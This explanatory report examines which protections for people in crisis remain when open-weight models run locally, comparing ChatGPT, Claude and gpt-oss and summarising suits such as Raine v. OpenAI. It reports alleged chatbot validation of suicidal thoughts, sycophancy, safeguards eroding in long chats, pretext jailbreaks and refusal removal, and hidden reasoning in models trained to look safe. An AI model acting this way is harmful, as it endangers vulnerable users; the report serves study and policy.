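# Which protections for vulnerable users remain when an AI model runs outside its provider's servers

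## Where a protection can sit, and what it means for it to survive

The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on computers their companies control, and people reach them through a website or an app. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, write that chatbots already serve millions of people as mental health support, including people in crisis. To protect users in distress, companies train the models to respond with care, scan conversations for signs of danger, display crisis line numbers and, in some cases, pass a conversation to a human reviewer.

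Some companies also publish models as files that anyone can download. A person with a reasonably good computer can run the model at home without going through a company. Some of the protection is in the file and the rest remains on the company's servers, so someone who talks to the same model in both places may get quite different help.

### From a typed message to an answer

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. During training, software adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and the developer then trains it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The finished numbers are the model's *weights*, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,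 2026) points out that most developers of these models withhold the training code and data, although people often call the models open source.

When someone types into a commercial chatbot, the app sends the message to the *provider*, a company that runs a model on its own servers and offers it to users. The provider's software adds a *system prompt* (instructions that tell the model how to behave) before the message, along with the earlier part of the conversation and sometimes notes from previous ones. A *classifier*, a separate model that labels messages, may check the text for signs of suicide risk before the main model answers, afterwards, or both. Depending on the label, the software can show a crisis line, switch the message to a different model that handles sensitive subjects better (*routing*), or hand the case to a reviewer, a relative or an emergency service (*escalation*). Companies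 differ in which steps they use, but all of them run on machines that the user does not control.

A program that runs a model locally does much less. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular ones, both rely on a free program called llama.cpp. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), llama.cpp loads the weights, manages the computer's memory, does the arithmetic for each token (a word or piece of a word) and lets the user or another program send it text. None of these steps checks a message for signs of danger. An app's maker can add such a check and supply a system prompt, but the user can usually rewrite the prompt or leave it empty.

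Who can do this at home depends on the size of the file. To produce one token, the processor must fetch billions of weights from memory, and a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop. Storing weights at this lower precision is called *quantisation*. It reduces numerical accuracy somewhat and sometimes quality, so a person with a small machine is often running a slightly different model from the one the developer tested.

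### Who stands between developer and user

Several parties may come between the company that trained an open-weight model and the person using it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, maps them. The developer publishes the weights. Other people may then *fine-tune* the model, training it further to change its behaviour, and publish the result as a *derivative*. A repository such as Hugging Face stores both originals and derivatives. An app maker writes a program for using these models. An *operator* offers users a chatbot that runs on its own model or another party's, though some laws define the word more narrowly. A *distributor* is whoever makes weights available for download, which can be the developer or the repository.

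One organisation can hold several of these roles. Ollama makes an app and maintains its own catalogue of downloadable models. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the largest repository now employs the people who maintain the software that runs many of its files. Hugging Face therefore has more places to put a protection than a repository that only stores files.

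The phrase "open model" also covers two arrangements that differ a great deal for someone in distress, and both differ from the provider's own service:

- In the developer's own service, such as ChatGPT, one company trains the model, runs it and deals with the users.
- Another company can download an open-weight model and serve it from its own machines. That company is then the provider. It can have accounts, logs and staff, and it can block a user.
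- On the user's own machine there is no provider at all. This is what *running locally* means.

A company that serves somebody else's model could do most of what OpenAI does for users of ChatGPT. According to Partnership on AI's map, hosting services that run models directly can likewise monitor use much as app makers can, though they may choose not to. The big change for protections therefore comes when a model moves onto a private machine. A user can make that move, or reverse it, almost without noticing. For example, SiliconANGLE reports that Ollama's tool runs a model either on the user's hardware or in Ollama's cloud.

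### How many people run models locally

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who run models on their own machines, and there is no count of those who do so for company or comfort. Existing figures measure only related quantities.

The largest user count comes from Ollama itself. The company reported 8.9 million developers a month in July 2026, about twice the number in January, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. That figure may include people who use only the cloud version, and it doesn't show how many of them chat with the models rather than write software with them. A much smaller count comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models at home. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, found 61,408 different commenters there between March 2023 and January 2025. These are people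 who like to discuss the hobby, and some of them complained that fragmented software and complicated installation made it hard to take up. It has since become easier, and a single Ollama command now downloads and starts a model.

A third figure, the share of role-play in open-weight use, is only weak evidence that open-weight models are mainly companions. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models at many companies. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens, and role-play made up about 52% of that third. But the study counts tokens, not people, and sorts only a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and replies by topic. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens across all models belonged to role-playing games. Every request also went to some company's servers,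 so the data exclude models on private machines, an objection raised in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a reply on the Mozilla.ai blog.

Many people use AI for companionship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, and cites a global survey in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. Some companion apps have tens of millions of users. Most people still use language models through the cloud, so companions that run locally probably account for a small share of this use, but that is a guess.

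### Who is vulnerable, and why this is not misuse

In this report, vulnerable users are minors, people who rely heavily on a chatbot for emotional support, and people with suicidal thoughts, an eating disorder, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally raised mood and level of activity). A large service can measure some of these groups. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI data in which about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs consistent with psychosis or mania, and about 0.15%, or around a million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. No one can produce equivalent figures for local use, because no one can observe it.

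Heavy reliance is harder to define than the other categories. Bengio and colleagues describe emotional dependence as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception with persistent negative feelings. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), treating the AI as a genuine companion was the form of over-reliance most often associated with harm. Some users who did this became distressed when they felt the AI gave them too little attention or care. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental illness, and note studies in which existing troubles lead people to use AI more.

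People also move between categories. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that someone can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, and that the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, which most AI systems have no information about. A check on one message at a time will miss much of what a clinician would ask about.

Most safety work focuses on people who misuse models rather than on vulnerable users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) observes that general testing centres on adversarial attacks and harmful requests, and concern about open weights has mostly been that criminals will remove the safeguards. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, though Bengio and colleagues note that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. That is some reassurance about criminals, but less about vulnerable people,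 who can use an altered model that somebody else has already published. Their incentive to get round safeguards may also be strongest when they are most at risk. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a writer who, while actively suicidal, got round a chatbot's safeguards by giving a false reason for the question.

Safeguards against misuse restrain one person to protect another, but safeguards for vulnerable users often restrain the person they protect, who may also choose the settings. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) lists the choices that companion platforms already offer, including the model, the memory settings and the storyline. Complaints about filters and policies recur in nine of the Reddit forums in *Technically Love* (2026), some of which have "no filter" or "uncensored" in their names. Lee and colleagues found members of r/LocalLLaMA who objected to "paternalistic" filters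 and valued open-weight models for letting them set their own safety standards.

Most of these people are not in danger. They want to write horror stories or erotic fiction, or they dislike a company deciding for them. They also value privacy, which may matter even more to a person in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and a model on a private machine lets them speak without that fear. An alert to a relative would take away that privacy. So people do not always see losing a protection meant for them as a loss, though they may be poor judges of this during a crisis.

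### Three classes and three questions

A protection is *carried in the weights* if every unmodified copy of the model has it. Examples include trained tendencies to suggest a crisis line or to refuse to give dangerous details. A modified copy may have lost these tendencies.

A protection is *rebuildable* if it is absent after download but an app maker or user can add it. For example, Meta publishes Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm. Developers who use Meta's models can add the classifier or leave it out.

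A protection is *provider-dependent* if it needs accounts, stored history, staff or control of the running service. Human review is one example, and repair is another. A company that finds a fault in its own service can correct it for everybody at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or make people install a better version. Whether these protections are available depends on who runs the model and where. A company that serves an open-weight model to the public has servers and can hire staff, so it can restore protections that are unavailable on a laptop.

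Three questions help classify any protection. Is it there by default after the model is downloaded? Does it hold in ordinary use? Can anyone other than the provider restore it?

The default matters because a person in crisis is unlikely to install a safety classifier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that in some contexts developers will have to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model.

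Ordinary use includes role-play, quantised copies and conversations that go on for hours, but not deliberate attacks. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged difficulty keeping protections working as a conversation gets longer. One possible reason is *persona drift*, a model's gradual departure from the assistant character it was trained to have. A protection can therefore be present in every copy of the weights and still be weak late in a long conversation.

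Whether a protection is restored depends a lot on who is in a position to restore it. In a companion app, that is the app maker, who has users to look after and may have a legal duty towards them. On a private machine with a general-purpose program, a parent might do it for a child, but an adult who lives alone would have to do it for himself.

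## ChatGPT and Claude: what each protection needs in order to work

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published fairly detailed descriptions of how their chatbots treat people in distress. Many of the mechanisms are the same. The biggest difference is that OpenAI involves other people more. Since May 2026, it can alert a friend or relative the user chose in advance, while Anthropic mainly adds a banner with helplines to Claude's responses.

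Most of what outsiders know about these mechanisms comes from the companies, and not everyone believes them. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over safety claims they consider unfounded (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The companies' descriptions are still good evidence of what each protection needs, which is easier to establish than how well it works.

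Some entries in the last column of this table are judgement calls, especially those for routing and safety summaries.

| Protection | What it reads | Where it runs | What it depends on | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive replies, refusals and referrals | The current conversation | In the model itself | Training | Carried in the weights |
| System prompt | Nothing (the model reads it) | In the provider's software | Someone to write it and a model that follows it | Rebuildable |
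| Helpline banner (Claude) | The current conversation | In Anthropic's consumer app | A classifier, an up-to-date list of helplines, the user's rough location | Rebuildable |
| Blocking of outputs (ChatGPT) | The model's answer | Between model and user | A classifier and control over what appears on screen | Rebuildable |
| Routing (ChatGPT) | The conversation so far | On OpenAI's servers | A second, more careful model | Rebuildable with enough hardware |
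| Break reminders (ChatGPT) | The length of the session | In the app | A clock | Rebuildable |
| Safety summaries (ChatGPT) | Earlier chats | On OpenAI's servers | Stored history and models trained to write and use the notes | Provider-dependent |
| Parental controls (ChatGPT) | A teenager's chats | In linked accounts | Two accounts and a willing parent | Provider-dependent |
| Age checks | What users state or reveal about their age | At sign-up and in chats | Accounts that the company can close | Provider-dependent |
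| Human review | Conversations that software has flagged | At the company | Trained staff | Provider-dependent |
| Trusted Contact (ChatGPT) | Signs of serious self-harm risk | On OpenAI's servers, then with reviewers | Staff and a contact who has agreed | Provider-dependent |
| Referral to police (ChatGPT) | Threats to other people | With reviewers | Staff and some way to identify the user | Provider-dependent |

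### What the model does by itself

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and reply with empathy. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line (988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK) or, elsewhere, to the directory findahelpline.com. Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers. The company judges what is appropriate using people's feedback and its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

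None of this needs a server after training. But a downloaded model will keep giving the phone numbers it learned, even if a helpline has since closed. It also has no information about which country the user is in unless the user or the app supplies it.

The best evidence of how much training can achieve without the other layers comes from tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, because it ran them without Claude's system prompt. The results show what a developer can train into a model, but Claude's weights are not public, and a typical downloadable model may well do worse. The figures are the share of responses that Anthropic judged appropriate.

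| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a troubled conversation partway through | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the first test, Anthropic wrote artificial messages with no context, such as requests for self-harm details from someone in crisis. It also included harmless questions, such as ones about suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of these, so it did not get its high score by refusing everything.

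The second test covered whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing, and whether it refused or revealed too much. Opus 4.5 fell short in about one scenario in seven, though some of those failures may have been clumsy rather than dangerous.

In the third test, the newer models continued real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly and that users had shared through the feedback button. This is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time, but Anthropic warns that this figure does not measure how well a fresh conversation would go.

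Opus 4.1 scored above 97% on single messages but only 56% in longer conversations, so a good single-message score is weak evidence of how a model will treat someone in a long conversation. OpenAI's figure from the same year is harder to interpret because it only compares two models. GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% relative to the older GPT-4o.

Claude did much worse at correcting course after it had flattered a user or agreed with their false beliefs. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of older conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so these figures can't be compared with the 91%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that encouraged it to push back, though some testers found the pushback excessive. For someone with psychosis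 or mania, whether the model corrects course may matter more than anything in the first table, since the banner's classifier mainly screens for suicide and self-harm.

Training also protects best where developers have concentrated their effort. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions over hundreds of conversations, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Most of the chatbots withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. Their safeguards on eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder often failed, especially when the researchers hid the user's intent, for example by posing as a novelist. Across sensitive mental health questions, the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed 81% of the time, while Claude was the safest overall.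 The researchers were trying to make the chatbots fail, so ordinary users would see fewer bad answers. Still, the commercial services protected users with eating disorders less than those at risk of suicide, so someone with an eating disorder has less protection to lose by moving to a private machine.

The system prompt adds to this training. Anthropic publishes its system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations, so anyone can copy the wording into a local program. Another model may follow that guidance less well than Claude does.

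### Software around the model

The Claude.ai app, not the Claude model, shows the helpline banner. It does so when a separate classifier flags suicidal thoughts, fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, or requests for advice about helping someone else in a conversation. The banner lists services from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner does not reappear for about two hours after each appearance. The banner can also link to a tool from the non-profit Koko for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

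Because the classifier is separate, the user may still see a helpline when Claude's reply is poor. On a private machine the reply may be just as good, but no separate system will show a helpline if it is poor.

An app maker could rebuild the banner fairly easily. Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's open classifier could detect suicide risk, and the app could link to ThroughLine's public directory. In its protocol on suicide risk, Anthropic describes this detection only for its own consumer app. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude therefore can't assume its users will see the banner, and those users can lose this protection even if no one downloads a model.

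ChatGPT also has classifiers that check answers and block those that go against the model's safety training. The blocking is stricter for minors and for people who have not logged in. A local app could do much the same by withholding each answer until a classifier has checked it, though this would make it somewhat slower and use more memory. Stricter rules for minors are harder to reproduce because the app would have to identify who was typing.

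Routing needs a second model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models take longer to answer, and OpenAI found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. The switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

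A company that serves open-weight models could fairly easily run a second model to handle worrying messages, but a laptop may have room for only one model. The app could forward those messages to a bigger model in the cloud, but they are probably the ones the user most wanted to keep on the laptop.

Break reminders are the easiest protection to rebuild. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and any app with a clock can do the same.

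### Notes, accounts and staff

A person's risk can become clear only over several conversations, but a model normally starts each one without information from the others. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how they work. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context, for instance by calming the conversation or refusing to give details.

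In OpenAI's tests across several chats, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI designed the test cases to be difficult, and the figures do not show how often the system still fails. If they are relative improvements, a rise from 50% to about 70% and a rise from 70% to about 97% would both count as 39%.

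The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Given the accuracy score, some notes probably contain mistakes about a person's most difficult moments.

OpenAI's safety summaries depend on the provider because they need stored history that the company manages. A local app could keep similar notes on the user's own disk. Storing them would be easier than finding a model that writes them reliably and another that uses them sensibly. The user could also delete the notes.

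Other protections need user accounts. On ChatGPT, a parent can link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, switch off memory or chat history, and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers are on by default. These protections all depend on a parent seeing a reason to set them up. Anthropic instead requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18 and has them confirm their age when they sign up. If a user later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic closes the account if it confirms that the user is under 18. In December 2025, Anthropic was also developing a classifier to estimate age from subtler signs.

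Age checks miss some users even when accounts are required because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, people can lie about their age. Without accounts, the provider has no account to close when a user turns out to be underage. A parent can still block programs on a child's computer, but has to know which ones to block.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact depends on the most people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

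1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text or in the app. It mentions that self-harm came up and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details of the chat.

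A local app could automatically email a relative, but no one would review the alert first, so every false alarm would reach the relative.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a clinical practice called a warm handoff, in which a professional personally connects a patient with the next source of help. Research has found it more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Trusted Contact is the closest either chatbot comes to this, though the reviewer never speaks to the user.

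OpenAI uses software to send conversations involving threats to other people to reviewers, who can ban the account and, if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

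### One evening, two chats

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has recently lost her job tells ChatGPT at eight in the evening that she has hardly slept for weeks and that her family would be better off without her. After an hour, she says she feels calmer and closes the chat. At eleven she opens a new one and asks for help with an affectionate letter to her sister, then for advice on finding a new home for her dog. Neither request would worry someone who hadn't seen the first chat.

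ChatGPT should respond to her first messages with sympathy and mention a crisis line. The router may pass some of them to a reasoning model. If the system rates the risk as serious enough, another model writes a note, perhaps that she called herself a burden on her family. When she asks about the dog, ChatGPT can use that note as a reason to ask whether she is thinking of ending her life before it lists animal shelters.

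Suppose she says yes, and her sister is her Trusted Contact. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister and suggests how she might contact her sister first. A reviewer looks at the case, ideally within the hour, and her sister gets a message.

Any of these steps can fail. Her remark about her family was indirect, so the system may never have written a note. She may not have nominated anyone, and a text message sent at midnight may go unread until morning.

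If she has the same two chats with an open-weight model on her laptop, the first may go just as well, because the sympathy and the referral come from the weights. But the second chat starts with an empty conversation. The old one may still be on her disk, but the model can't access it unless the program includes it in the new chat. The model receives only a request for a letter and a question about a dog. The sensible response is to help with both, so even an excellent model would probably fail her. If she had continued the first chat, the model would also have had her earlier messages, as long as they still fitted within the amount of text it can process at once.

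An app maker could close part of this gap by storing notes on the laptop. With a note like the one above, the local model might also ask her whether she was thinking of ending her life. If she said yes, the app could show her a helpline, but no reviewer would read her answer.

### When a provider's protections fail

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. An open-weight model could have the same weakness. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had let through some content because they underestimated its seriousness.

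The best-known allegations of failure come from *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that, according to the suit, the systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

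The parents also allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules. They say that in May 2024 it replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the parents, their son's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

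OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its court filing, it called the death a tragedy and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the original complaint quoted only selected parts of his chats.

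Both sides' figures could be correct. If so, the trained referral worked more than 100 times and the classifier also worked, but no person acted on what it found. The review process OpenAI described that August was for threats to others, and the company introduced alerts to parents only after the lawsuit. A provider can have the detection, the account and the staff and still not connect them, which is one reason not to compare local models with an idealised commercial service.

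The case has not been resolved. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

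One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after his son expressed suicidal thoughts. He also said the family had never worried about the technology. Parents who feel that way have little reason to set up the parental controls OpenAI offers.

Decisions about whether to refer users to the police have also led to lawsuits. Families sued OpenAI after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Their law firm, Edelson, says the complaints allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI allegedly banned the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened a second one. Further suits allege that public relations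 officials overrode the safety team's advice to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

### The costs of monitoring

Even an accurate classifier will raise many false alarms, because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, it would flag 900,000 people by mistake every week. Northeastern University cites an OpenAI estimate that around a million people a week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even if the classifier caught all of them, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

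Clinicians can't predict suicide well either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Many of the others may still be suffering and welcome help, but it would be a mistake to treat every alarm as a sign that someone is about to die.

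The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. A banner takes the user one click to dismiss, and Anthropic says it would rather show it too often than miss someone. A message to a relative can damage trust, which is a good reason for OpenAI to have a person check it first. A police visit can be dangerous in itself, particularly for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

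Monitoring also means that software scans, and strangers sometimes read, what people write in distress. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to those of HIPAA, the US health-records privacy law, and that users often can't tell how long companies keep such disclosures or whether the companies train models on them.

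People who hide suicidal thoughts from doctors may be the users who most need these protections. If they know that a worrying sentence may bring in a reviewer, they can leave it out, and then neither the classifier nor the model can respond to it. Trusted Contact avoids some of this harm by being optional, since nobody gets an alert about a user who has not enrolled, but it does nothing for isolated people who have no one to nominate.

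Some users mainly object to losing control. Turley's statement on routing was a response to strong reactions from ChatGPT users, some of whom had chosen one model and were switched to another. Some safeguards can also feel like rejection. Under Google's published approach, Gemini may respond to a message it flags as high-risk with crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off in a crisis may do harm.

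A local model avoids many of these problems because no company stores the conversation, reviews it or switches the model halfway through. Someone who would have told ChatGPT nothing may tell a local model the truth and get a decent trained reply, including a crisis line. The unmonitored model could be safer for that person, but it is probably worse for someone who would have been open with ChatGPT and had a sister ready to answer a message. It is hard to say which group is larger, because people in the first group avoid the monitoring that would be needed to count them.

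## OpenAI's gpt-oss: what was shipped with the weights and what could not follow

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT, so anyone can compare what it released with what it kept. The smaller model matters more here because people can run it at home. It has 20.9 billion weights in a file of about 13.7 GB, and OpenAI designed it to run on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. The larger model needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which very few homes have.

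OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default. In the model card, it warned developers that they might need extra safeguards and said that after release it could not add protections to the copies or revoke anyone's access. The download did not come with ChatGPT's classifiers, routing or reviewers.

### What OpenAI trained into the models

OpenAI trained gpt-oss in much the same way as its other reasoning models. For safety, it used *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model the company's written policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI also quantised most of the weights to about 4 bits each during post-training, instead of leaving that to others, so the downloaded model should behave like the one OpenAI tested.

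The tests covered requests that OpenAI's policies disallow. The figures are the share of responses that an automated grader did not find unsafe.

| Self-harm test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 99.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard conversations: intent | 95.0% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Hard conversations: instructions | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 73.5% |

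OpenAI's recent models all score close to 100% on the standard requests, so the company planned to stop publishing that test. In the harder multi-turn conversations, which look more like real use of ChatGPT, gpt-oss-20b gave an unsafe response about one time in ten.

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, responded unsafely to more than a quarter of the hard requests for instructions. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to gpt-oss-20b that week would have lost the classifiers but used a model that was less likely to reveal dangerous details, at least on this test.

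The grader checked only for unsafe content, so a curt refusal with no sympathy or phone number would pass. The scores therefore measure how often the models avoided doing harm, without measuring how often they helped.

Helping a vulnerable user may also require facts, and gpt-oss-20b is a poor source of them. Its training data end in June 2024. Without web access, it gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. It will probably get 988, the US crisis line, right because that number is common on the web, but it is more likely to get a small country's helpline wrong.

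Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI chose not to train this reasoning to look safe, because a model trained that way can learn to hide its reasoning while still misbehaving. The reasoning can therefore contain false claims, or language that OpenAI's policies would not allow in an answer. OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users, but a program on a home computer that displays everything the model writes would show it unfiltered to a distressed person.

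OpenAI also tested what a skilled and well-funded attacker could achieve by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, but only for biological, chemical and cyber threats. The model card contains no equivalent test for self-harm.

Still, the card is a reasonable minimum for other developers of open-weight models. It gives each model size's self-harm scores on difficult conversations, next to scores for familiar commercial models. Such a card would be more useful if it also included a score for offering help and scores in several languages. On a general-knowledge test, gpt-oss-20b answered about 80% of questions correctly in French and 50% in Yoruba. Its responses to users in crisis may well vary between languages too.

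### When an app relies on a system prompt

An app maker who builds on gpt-oss will probably put much of the extra protection in a system prompt. In a companion app, the prompt might tell the model to stop role-playing and give a helpline number if the user mentions suicide. This works only if the model keeps following the prompt when the user asks it to do something else.

OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to give the system message, which whoever runs the model can set, priority over the app developer's message, and to give both priority over the user's. Both models followed this ranking less reliably than o4-mini, and OpenAI wrote that it did not fully understand why.

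In one OpenAI test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss model followed the system message 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. In another test, the developer's message banned a phrase. The larger model matched o4-mini at 91%, but the smaller one scored 66%. Both gpt-oss models were better at keeping a password secret, scoring about 95% or more.

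These were deliberate tricks, which people in distress don't usually try. But a lonely user who types "never break character, whatever I say" creates the same kind of conflict without meaning any harm, and an app maker can't count on gpt-oss-20b to follow the safety instruction when that happens.

The refusals that OpenAI trained into the models gave better protection than the same rules in a prompt would have. Against known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), both models did about as well as o4-mini. But most app makers write only the prompt. OpenAI suggests that developers fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but that takes far more skill than writing instructions, and a small companion app may have nobody who can do it.

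On a private machine, the user can usually edit the system prompt, so how reliably the model follows it matters less. Reliability matters most in apps that hide the prompt from users and whose developers assume the model will follow it.

### A correction that stayed on OpenAI's servers

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians contributed, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies.

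OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares a new version of GPT-5 with the one from 15 August. In conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. For unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. It also rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions.

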